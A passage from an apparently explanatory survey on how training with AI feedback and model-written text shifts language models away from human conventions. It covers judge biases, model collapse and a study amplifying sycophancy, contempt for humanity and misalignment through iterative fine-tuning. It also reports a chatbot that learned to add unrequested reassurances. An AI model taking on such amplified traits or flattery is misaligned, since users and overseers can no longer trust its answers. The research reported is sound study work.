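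*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a model trained to imitate a large collection of human driving. This raised a standard score for realistic driving from 0.710 to 0.741, while the best pure imitator scored 0.766. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a driving policy to a city with no recorded human driving to imitate.

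### Whether anchoring preserves human mistakes

An agent that stays close to human play might also keep human mistakes, but the piKL objective limits how much value it can lose this way. Always playing the most valuable action a* would incur a penalty of λ · log(1/τ(a*)). The policy that maximizes the objective must do at least as well after its own penalty, so it gives up at most that much value if the other players' behaviour is held fixed.

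If people find the best action only 1% of the time, the loss is at most 0.46 when λ is 0.1, a large part of a game's total score of 1. When λ is 0.0001, the value Diplodocus uses for its own moves, the loss is less than 0.0005. The greater danger is that a good action is not among the 30 candidates the agent considers. Diplodocus reduces this risk by taking its candidates from a network trained in self-play. One expert reviewer thought that some of Diplodocus-Low's moves were stronger than those a person would have played.

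An anchor makes some mistakes that the people it imitates would not. Imitators of strong players tend to play worse than the people they copy, perhaps because they do not plan ahead. In chess, Jacob and colleagues corrected some of these errors by adding search to a network that imitated players rated around 1900. The network then predicted those players' moves more accurately (54.3%, up from 53.2%), and with suitable settings it won more than 85% of its games against the version without search.

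The driving experiments also show that agents can perform much better than a poor anchor. The imitator trained on 30 minutes of data reached its destination without an accident in only 37% of scenes with recorded traffic, while the agent anchored to it succeeded in 97%. But anchoring raised the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. With an anchor trained on only ten minutes of driving, the success rate fell to 94%, below the 97% of agents with no anchor, and collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

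## AI feedback in place of human feedback

The anchored agents in Diplomacy and driving were kept close to records of human behaviour. Chatbot developers usually have no record of the best answer to a question, and what people count as a good answer depends partly on conventions, such as how long it should be or how it should decline a request. In RLHF, people compare answers, and the chatbot learns these conventions from their choices. In RLAIF, a model makes the comparisons, so the chatbot learns people's conventions only as far as the model's choices match theirs.

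### From written principles to a reward

People first write principles or a rubric that lists what to look for. A judge model then reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the one that fits better. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF, except that the reward model learns to predict the judge's choices instead of people's.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this pipeline to make a chatbot less harmful. They wrote 16 principles for the judge, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each comparison they drew a principle at random and recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer. They trained the reward model on these probabilities instead of only on which answer the judge preferred, so the training data showed when two answers were nearly tied. Before this, they had the chatbot criticise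 and rewrite its own replies to harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites gave reinforcement learning a better starting point.

People still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, while the judge supplied 182,831 about harm. Crowdworkers then rated the chatbot as more harmless than one trained entirely on human comparisons, but the test put human feedback at a disadvantage. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers simply for the more harmless answer, which probably led them to reward evasive replies. For the new test, it told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, a rule that the chatbot trained on the older human comparisons had not been trained to follow.

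Developers have since extended AI feedback beyond comparisons. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards, which allow reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

### Human ratings of the two methods

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) made a closer comparison by training models on the same datasets with either the original human labels or labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. People then rated the models' outputs.

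| Measure | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with people, best instructions | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| People preferring the RLAIF model to the RLHF model | 50% | 52% | Not tested |
| Harmless answers, RLAIF and RLHF | Not tested | Not tested | 88% and 76% |

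In all three tasks, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate, meaning it more often gave the higher score to the answer that people chose. But people liked the final models about equally in two tasks and rated the RLAIF model safer in the third. Based on these ratings, AI feedback seemed a fair substitute for human feedback, and Lee and colleagues estimated that it cost less than a tenth as much.

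The judge's 78% agreement on summaries is slightly higher than the 73% to 77% that earlier researchers estimated for agreement among people on the same dataset. But the judge's figure covers only pairs on which the human rater was confident, and these are presumably easier.

Training also worked with a much weaker judge, the smallest PaLM 2 model, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs. In 56% of pairs, it picked the same position after the researchers swapped the two summaries. People still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the large judge's labels. The researchers averaged the verdicts from both orders, which cancels much of the position bias. A reward model trained on many comparisons also averages out random mistakes, but not a consistent preference for one kind of answer.

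### Preference for a model's own text and for AI text in general

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two sets, and each then compared its own summaries with those written by people and by the other models. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the model favoured its own summaries. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on one set of articles and 0.91 on the other. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 stayed close to 0.5.

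The researchers did not measure which summaries were better, so GPT-4's scores for its own summaries may partly reflect their quality. They also tested the effect of labelling each summary with its author. On the first set of articles, GPT-4's score for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped, so it tended to choose whichever summary carried its name. On the second set, swapping the labels only lowered this score from 0.94 to 0.89. Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries also raised its preference for them, from 0.58 to 0.90 on the first set. This suggests, but does not prove, that recognition and preference are linked.

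Model judges also disagree with people about text the judges did not write. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) started with 109 product descriptions written by people. GPT-4 reduced each description to a list of features, and a model wrote a new description from the list. Another model was then shown two descriptions of the same product, presented as different products, and had to recommend one.

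The project's final results, published in 2025, cover five models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated these results from the trial records. All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. This is the largest departure from human judgement in these studies, although the human figure comes from a small group of research assistants. The evidence of a departure is weaker for abstracts of scientific papers. In the 2024 version of the study, the assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time and the human ones 32%, so a model with the same preference may simply be choosing the better writing.

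Żatuchin then asked whether each model favoured its own text more than the other four did. The average extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of five points, so any such effect is small compared with the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's descriptions. A developer can't rely on another company's model to correct the bias, because that model may share it.

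### Judges that favour their own students

An AI judge can also favour a model that was trained on the judge's own output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

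The researchers' leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with its average win rate from both teachers in the pair. For two evenly matched students, a score of 24% means that each teacher gives its own student a 62% win rate, while the other teacher gives that student 38%. The scores were 24% and 28% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini, depending on the student model, and 16% and 22% for Llama paired with Gemini. They were close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama, so the effect did not appear in every pair.

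Leakage was weaker between different models from the same family, averaging 9% when the judge was closely related to the teacher and 3% when it was more distantly related. Leakage also fell, from 24% to 5%, when the teachers only compared answers and the students learned from those comparisons. RLAIF also uses such comparisons, so it may pass on less of a teacher's style than training on the teacher's own answers.

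The judges did little better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. The students had evidently picked up recognisable traits from their teachers' data. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Which traits people and models reward

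*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied which traits judges reward, using 10,000 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo had each judged every pair of answers. Another model then marked which answer in each pair showed more of traits such as length and formality. The strength of a judge's preference for a trait runs from −1 to 1. It measures how far the judge's choices match the trait beyond chance, scaled down if few pairs differ in that trait.

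| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |

These are among the traits on which the judges differed most, yet their preferences all lean in the same direction. On length, GPT-4-Turbo is almost identical to the non-experts, and both differ more from the experts. On formality and bold text, the model differs from both groups. The figures are only correlations, so a judge might, for example, choose longer answers because they contain more information.

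### How selection enlarges a small bias

Differences of a few hundredths look harmless, but training does not draw answers at random. It searches for the ones that score highest.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are poor, and one in ten of each kind contains a stock phrase that people neither like nor dislike. An AI judge gives 1 point for a good answer and 0.05 for the phrase. The judge agrees with people whenever they prefer one answer to the other, so a test of agreement on those pairs would not reveal that it favors the phrase.

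Suppose an optimiser generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If any good answer contains the phrase, the optimiser keeps one of those answers. Each answer has a 5% chance of being both good and containing the phrase, so for n of ten or more, the probability that the kept answer contains the phrase is very close to 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Answers generated | Winners containing the phrase |
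|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

The result would be the same if the phrase earned 0.001 points, because the bonus only has to break ties. A judge that broke ties at random would leave the share at 10%.

A favored phrase spreads more slowly when answers differ in quality by small degrees, since a slightly better answer without the phrase can still score higher. If quality follows a bell curve and the phrase adds a fifth of a standard deviation to an answer's score, the highest-scoring of 100 answers contains the phrase about 15% of the time. A steady bias therefore does the most damage when answers are equally good, as they are when they differ only in convention.

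Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. Among equally good answers, a reward bonus of 0.05 for the phrase, with the penalty weight β at 0.01, multiplies the phrase's odds by 148 and raises its share from 10% to 94%. Training another model on the winning answers can raise that share further.

Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained for too long on AI feedback. Their chatbot began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts. One answer rejecting white supremacy ended by telling the user they were valued and worthy. They reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, used many principles instead of one, and trained the reward model on less extreme probabilities. Based mostly on reading samples, they thought the answers improved.

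### Human raters are biased too

People are not a perfect standard either. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, and Findeis and colleagues found that visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, favour longer, more heavily formatted and more confident answers. Optimising for human feedback would exaggerate these preferences, just as optimising for a model's feedback exaggerates the model's preferences.

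Human raters also disagree with each other a good deal, but if their mistakes differ, a reward model trained on many raters can average them out. A single judge model repeats the same preference in every comparison, and the results of Laurito and colleagues suggest that using several models may not help if they all share it. Averaging does not remove biases that most people share, and the human bias on length may be as strong as a model's.

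Defenders of AI feedback can also point out that people write the principles. A list of 16 principles is much easier to inspect and criticise than tens of thousands of private votes, and the judge's understanding of a word like "polite" comes largely from human text. However, the principles leave many choices open. If two answers are both polite, a principle about politeness doesn't settle which one the judge should choose. People's comparisons contain information about such cases that a short list leaves out.

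Whether a shared human preference is a bias depends partly on the purpose. A chatbot has good reason to adopt a style that its users consistently prefer to an equally accurate one, but not to make confident errors because users prefer them. AI feedback is therefore easier to defend for judging facts or harm than for deciding how an answer should sound.

### Correcting the judge

The easiest correction is to show the judge a few examples of human judgements. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, two examples raised the judge's agreement with people on harmless dialogue from 69.4% to 72.1%, but slightly lowered it on helpful dialogue and summaries. Adding eight examples to more detailed instructions cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

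Li and colleagues had more success with calibration, which uses a separate set of examples to estimate a judge's bias and then adjusts its scores. They gathered human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's text, and had GPT-4 judge them. They measured bias as how often the judge wrongly chose the related answer, minus how often it wrongly chose the other. Calibration reduced this by 59%, from 17.8 to 7.3 points. The bias was 18.3 points when they changed the judge's instructions and 18.7 when they paraphrased the answers, even though rewriting had helped in the earlier experiment.

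Calibration can be cheap because it may require estimating only one number. A developer can measure a rate near 50% to within about five percentage points with 400 human comparisons, which would cost $520 at $1.30 each. But the developer has to know which bias to look for, and correcting one bias leaves the others in place.

Mixing human and AI labels has given less encouraging results. Lee and colleagues trained a summary model on both and found no improvement over human labels alone. People preferred the mixed model to the starting model 71% of the time, and they preferred the model trained only on human labels to the starting model 74% of the time, a difference that could be chance. The experiment used similar amounts of each kind of label, but AI labels are so cheap that a developer could collect far more of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*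 (2026) describes newer theoretical work proving that a few good human labels can help recover human preferences from many biased AI ones.

Another plan is to send only the hard comparisons to people. *Hybrid Preferences*, the 2025 study by Miranda and colleagues that produced the MultiPref dataset, is about learning which comparisons to give to people and which to a model. The hard ones are difficult to recognise. One obvious signal is a judge changing its choice when the answers swap places, which the large PaLM 2 judge did in 18% of the summary pairs. But this signal misses any bias strong enough to decide the choice in both orders. On the second set of news articles used by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 chose its own summary in both orders 88% of the time and changed its choice only 9% of the time. People asked to settle only the changed verdicts would never have seen most of the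 comparisons that raised the question of bias. Some of the human labels should therefore go to comparisons where the judge makes the same choice in both orders.

### What a fixed budget buys

Most studies comparing human and AI feedback use equal numbers of labels, which ignores the main attraction of AI feedback, its lower cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal spending. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one or two cents. For each synthetic comparison, one model writes the conversation and another judges the answers 32 times. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

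The researchers fine-tuned three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data. A separate model judged their answers against reference answers from the human datasets. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. With $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. Human data never caught up on summaries, where Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

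Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. The untrained Qwen 2.5 model won 41% of its summary comparisons, but only 20% after training on 230 human examples, and it needed about 6,000 to recover. The kind of human data also mattered. Preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models worse at helpfulness than before training, while comparisons by instructed annotators kept improving them as the budget grew.

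The gains from synthetic data stopped early. For Olmo 3, the win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 level, while the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Developers can easily measure this share during training as an early warning.

Splitting $13,000 between human and AI feedback did not combine their strengths, even when 95% to 99% of the money went to human data. Llama 3.1 won 52% to 56% of its summary comparisons when trained on the mixtures, less than when trained on either source alone.

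These results are better evidence about cost than about human conventions. The two kinds of data differ in who wrote the prompts and answers as well as in who judged them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. A model also did the scoring, and model judges may share a bias toward model-written text. For summaries, its instructions were to give no weight to whether a summary "reads like something a human would write". In a small but reassuring check of 50 comparisons per task, the scoring model agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. Length does not seem to explain the advantage of synthetic data, because models trained on it wrote shorter answers.

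None of these experiments measured how many human comparisons it would take to restore people's preferences in a chatbot that AI feedback had already changed. Lee and colleagues suggested a similar sequence, AI feedback followed by human feedback on the resulting model's answers, but left it for future work. The human raters would then see any habits the AI judge had encouraged, which might not appear in comparisons collected before the training.

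## Repeated training on model-written text

A model that writes its successors' training text can pass on its wording, facts and opinions, whereas a model that only judges answers influences its successors through its choices alone. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, that can follow when successive models train on their predecessors' output. Discussions of it often fail to distinguish a loss of variety in a model's output from a shift in its average output away from the human average. Either can happen without the other, and they have different remedies.

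### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A Gaussian, or bell curve, is simple enough to show both changes exactly. Suppose the formality of people's letters follows a bell curve with variance σ². We fit a new curve to M of these letters, draw M artificial letters from it, fit another curve to those, and repeat. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the curve that makes the samples most probable. That curve's mean is the samples' average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that average.

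This variance tends to be slightly too small, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is σ²(1 − 1/M), so the expected variance after t generations is

σ²(1 − 1/M)ᵗ.

With M = 100, 99% of the variance remains after one generation and about 37% after 100.

The mean moves too, because the average of 100 samples rarely equals the mean of the curve they came from. Its expected squared displacement after t generations is σ²[1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵗ], which equals the expected loss of variance. After 100 generations, the mean is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started. The direction is random, so when many separate chains of models start from the same population, their means spread apart but the average of those means stays close to the original.

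The 37% average overstates how much variance a typical chain keeps. The median chain keeps only about 13%, but a few chains keep much more and pull the average up.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for most later work. It proves that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even when each estimate of the variance is corrected to be right on average, because the errors multiply. If one generation halves the variance and the next raises it by half, the average factor is 1 but only 75% of the variance remains.

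They also prove that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders, not because the variance shrinks, though readers could easily assume the opposite.

### Rare words and minority opinions

The same process removes words. If a word is missing from one generation's sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it can't come back. A word that is expected to appear once in the sample has about a 37% chance of not appearing, however large the sample is.

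Opinions behave the same way. Suppose 90% of texts take one side of a question and 10% take the other, so two random texts disagree 18% of the time. On average, that rate is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, as the variance was, so with M = 100 it falls to 6.6% after 100 generations. Eventually only one opinion is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of any particular outcome being the one left equals its original share, so the minority view would replace the majority view in one chain out of ten.

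Total collapse is slow when there is a lot of data. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of generations before it happens is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. With the amount of text now available, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. Rare content can still vanish in a single generation.

Sampling settings can speed up the loss. Developers often generate text at a temperature T below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. This favours outputs that were already likely. If a single word expresses the opinion, a temperature of 0.8 cuts the minority's share from 10% to 6% after one generation and to about 0.1% after five, even with unlimited samples. Variety falls, and this time the average moves in the same direction in every chain.

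### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on the wikitext2 dataset. They then had it continue every passage in the dataset and used the continuations to train the next generation. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on human text. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original, the increase was minor.

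Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Collapse therefore reduced variety and added errors. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, and this probably made the loss of variety worse.

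In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) followed larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, through ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Rare variants disappeared first, and word forms became more regular in English, German and Turkish. Irregular forms are good examples of conventions, because "goed" would work as well as "went" if everyone used it. Losses depended on frequency in a way that closely matched data on how people regularise language (R² = 0.94). Models that learn from each other may thus change a language in a direction human learners also favour, but without a community of speakers to keep the old forms in use.

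### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, each generation's text replaced most or all of the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that this is unrealistic, because old text stays available when new text appears. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, starting a new model for each generation. The error on test stories rose with every generation when they replaced the earlier data with synthetic text, but stayed level or fell when they added the synthetic text to the earlier data.

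Dataset size did not explain the difference. In a further test, the training set grew just as fast but contained only synthetic text from the latest model, and performance still declined, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from d inputs. Each round produces T new examples with noise of variance σ². If new examples replace old ones, the expected test error after n rounds is

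n · σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If the examples from each round accumulate, the factor n becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The examples from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they are added, so their noise shifts the model 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

| Rounds | Error if data are replaced | Error if data are all synthetic but growing | Error if data accumulate | Original data in the accumulated set |
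|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 1% |

The errors are multiples of the error after the first round. Accumulating data works even though the original data become a tiny share of the total.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that every round reuses the same inputs and adds the same number of examples. It also assumes that the noise is independent and averages zero. A language model sampled at a low temperature violates this last assumption because its errors are biased in the same direction every time.

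Accumulation also keeps the bell curve close to the original. With 100 samples added per generation, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, and the mean typically stays within 0.13 standard deviations of its original value.

The experiments are weaker evidence about human conventions than they seem, because the "real" stories came from TinyStories, a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The comparison was therefore between two kinds of machine text. A stable average error can also hide a loss of variety. When the researchers trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation kept major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when accumulation avoids collapse, it gives a worse final model than training purely on real data.

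### The dispute over how much human text is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that, in a regression setting, even 1% synthetic data in the training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. If a fixed share of the examples is systematically wrong, a model trained on more data only fits the faulty mixture more precisely.

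This result is compatible with the bounded error because Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether the error can keep falling, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether it rises forever. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called that collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

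In later work, the outcome depends on how developers use the synthetic data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that mixing real and synthetic examples leaves an error that more data cannot remove, but that a simple two-stage procedure avoids it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training language models on synthetic data. Mixing rephrased human text with natural text did no harm at foreseeable scales, but textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often did, even alongside a large share of natural text. Rephrasing is likely safer because it changes the wording but keeps much of what a person chose to write about.

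The source of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. A model trained only on another model's output can remain stable if the other model learns only from stable sources. But a model that receives data from an unstable source, even through intermediaries, collapses in a wide range of settings.

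Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that earlier guarantees underestimated the amount of human data needed because they relied on a poor measure of the distance between models. If one model uses only the first half of a vocabulary of n words and another uses only the second half, each with equal probabilities, the ordinary straight-line distance between them is 2/√n. For 50,000 words, that is less than 0.01, although the models have no words in common. The researchers' preferred measure gives such a pair the maximum distance whatever the vocabulary size.

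With this measure, the guarantee that error shrinks in proportion to 1/n requires the ratio of human to synthetic data to grow faster than n to the power 5/2. For 50,000 words, n to the power 5/2 is over 500 billion, so nobody could follow this condition in practice. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and practical training may need a far lower ratio.

Their model of training is still useful for small cases. Let h be an opinion's share of human text, μ the number of human texts per synthetic one, and τ(θ) the share that a model produces after temperature sampling when it has learned the share θ. If the model learns its data exactly, the share settles where

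θ = [τ(θ) + μh] / (1 + μ).

For an opinion in 10% of human texts and a temperature of 0.8, this gives:

| Human texts per synthetic text | Long-run share of the opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% |

No fixed amount of human text brings the share fully back to 10%, because each new batch of synthetic text lowers it again. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would stop synthetic text from lowering the share and would require far less human text.

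By late 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether including real data in training prevents model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports both that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that a high enough ratio of real data keeps models stable. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that reusing a small part of the original data each round slows collapse but does not prevent it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse.

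A developer who only counts how many outputs fall into a category can also miss the loss of its typical examples. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing, with fresh real examples in every round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added random noise to generated images, which pushed other items into the loose "bag" category and typical bags away from its centre.

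### Filtering by people or checkers

Another proposal is to discard bad synthetic text instead of adding more human text. Guo and colleagues compared keeping all of each generation's passages, a random 70%, and the best 70%. A larger model chose the best passages by testing whether it could answer questions about them, summarise them faithfully and find their statements consistent.

The study measured how reliably sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The same rise and fall occurred when training began with artificially regular text, so it did not come only from cleaning up noisy data. Only the quality filter sustained the measure. Discarding text at random did not help, so the benefit came from the filter's choices and not from the smaller dataset.

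A checker of this kind can keep text understandable while still letting it drift from how people write. It is unlikely to reject a regular verb form that people don't use, or to prefer a rare phrase to a common one with the same meaning. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies imperfect checkers and finds that the short-term gain depends on how biased and how selective they are.

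Even a slight bias in the filter adds up over many rounds. Suppose two styles start out equally common, and the filter accepts 70% of texts in one and 60% in the other. Each round multiplies the ratio of the first style to the second by 7/6, so after ten rounds the first style makes up 82% of the text. If the filter is a model, it may favor machine writing, as model judges have been shown to do.

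People would be better filters for questions of human taste, but they can only choose from what the model has written. If a phrase or opinion has disappeared from its output, selection can't restore it, so someone has to write it again or recover it from older text.

### Do a model's traits grow stronger?

Collapse usually refers to a loss of variety and general quality. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, asked instead whether a particular tendency grows when a model trains on its own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

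They gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, which they represented with risky financial advice. A small set of model-written examples introduced the trait. The researchers then trained each model on its predecessor's output in one of three ways:

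- **Supervised fine-tuning:** a chat model imitated the previous model's answers to requests for advice.
- **Document training:** a model imitated free-form documents that the previous model had written.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** a model trained on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100 on 12 questions. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model given the trait.

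When models learned by imitation, traits mostly persisted or faded. Each cycle normally restarted from the original model, so only the text carried the trait forward. With enough examples, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Document training amplified traits in only 12 of 270 trials, five for bliss, five for NVIDIA and two for misalignment.

The exceptions were fragile. In one supervised setting, belief in luck grew when it had been introduced with 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle when it had been introduced with 26. When the researchers repeated several cases of amplification with new random choices, the amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that retrained that model as well. This was partly because the first step was so sensitive to small changes that a retrained model often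 barely had the trait to begin with. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples could raise the first model's score from just above 5 to above 40.

DPO gave a different result when one model kept training from cycle to cycle. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. Belief in luck and bliss grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs, but contempt for humanity grew only moderately and misalignment hardly grew at all.

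Traits mostly did not grow when each DPO cycle restarted from the original model. In the one exception, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, the score stopped rising after the second cycle. To see why restarting matters, suppose 10% of answers show a trait and each cycle triples its odds. After five cycles, the share reaches 96% if training continues from the last model, but only 25% if every cycle restarts from the original. The KL penalty did little to limit trait growth in the continual runs, because its reference changed along with the model being trained, as in reference resets.

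Roe and colleagues found no amplification of the trait when they kept training one model on its own documents. The trait grew steadily when they combined continual training with a preference that always pointed away from the original model.

Amplification usually damaged the writing. One supervised model scored near the maximum for belief in luck while producing mostly emojis. Continual DPO did less damage, although it made sentences much shorter. It is the most worrying case because the model can still appear to work normally. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another. Their experiments used small datasets, two model families and no real users, so the results may not carry over to the training of leading models.

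### What fresh human text can repair

The variety of a language model's output and its average behaviour can also change separately. In the continual DPO runs, Roe and colleagues measured variety by estimating how many next words were plausible at each step. In runs where belief in luck grew, this number rose at first, so a developer who tracked only variety would have seen an improvement while the model moved towards the trait. The number fell sharply only in the runs that also lost coherence.

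Fresh human text can repair both kinds of loss, but at different speeds. In the bell curve example, 100 generations left 37% of the variance and moved the mean 0.8 of a standard deviation. If people now write ten of every 100 samples, each generation moves the mean back by a tenth of the remaining distance. The expected variance recovers to about 80% of the original within seven generations and eventually settles near 95%.

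Rare content recovers far more slowly, since it returns only when someone writes it. If a word occurs in one human text out of 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 new texts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When something in the training, such as a low temperature or a biased preference, keeps pushing the average away from that of human text, adding human text can limit the shift but can't fully reverse it until the developer removes the cause.

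None of these language-model experiments trained a collapsed model on human text until it recovered. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started a new model for every round, and Guo and colleagues went back to the same base model each time. In such experiments the damage is in the text, so training the base model on human text again would avoid it in one step. But this would replace the collapsed model without showing whether it could be restored. Roe and colleagues' remedy for continual DPO is also a restart, and they did not test whether human examples could remove a trait that had already grown.

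If the original model and data still exist, a developer may be able to fix the drift just by going back to them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading laboratories have already collected large amounts of human text. But restarting discards anything useful the later model learned, and the stored text lacks conventions that people have adopted since it was collected. To train a model on those conventions, developers need new human writing, which is getting harder to identify as machine vocabulary spreads online.

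## Reasoning traces that depart from ordinary language

Synthetic text still gives a model examples to imitate, but many current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which provides none. In RLVR, a program checks the model's final answer. The text the model writes while it works towards that answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, usually receives no reward of its own. Developers read traces to find mistakes and bad behaviour, which is harder if the words no longer mean what they appear to mean.

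### What a reward for the answer leaves open

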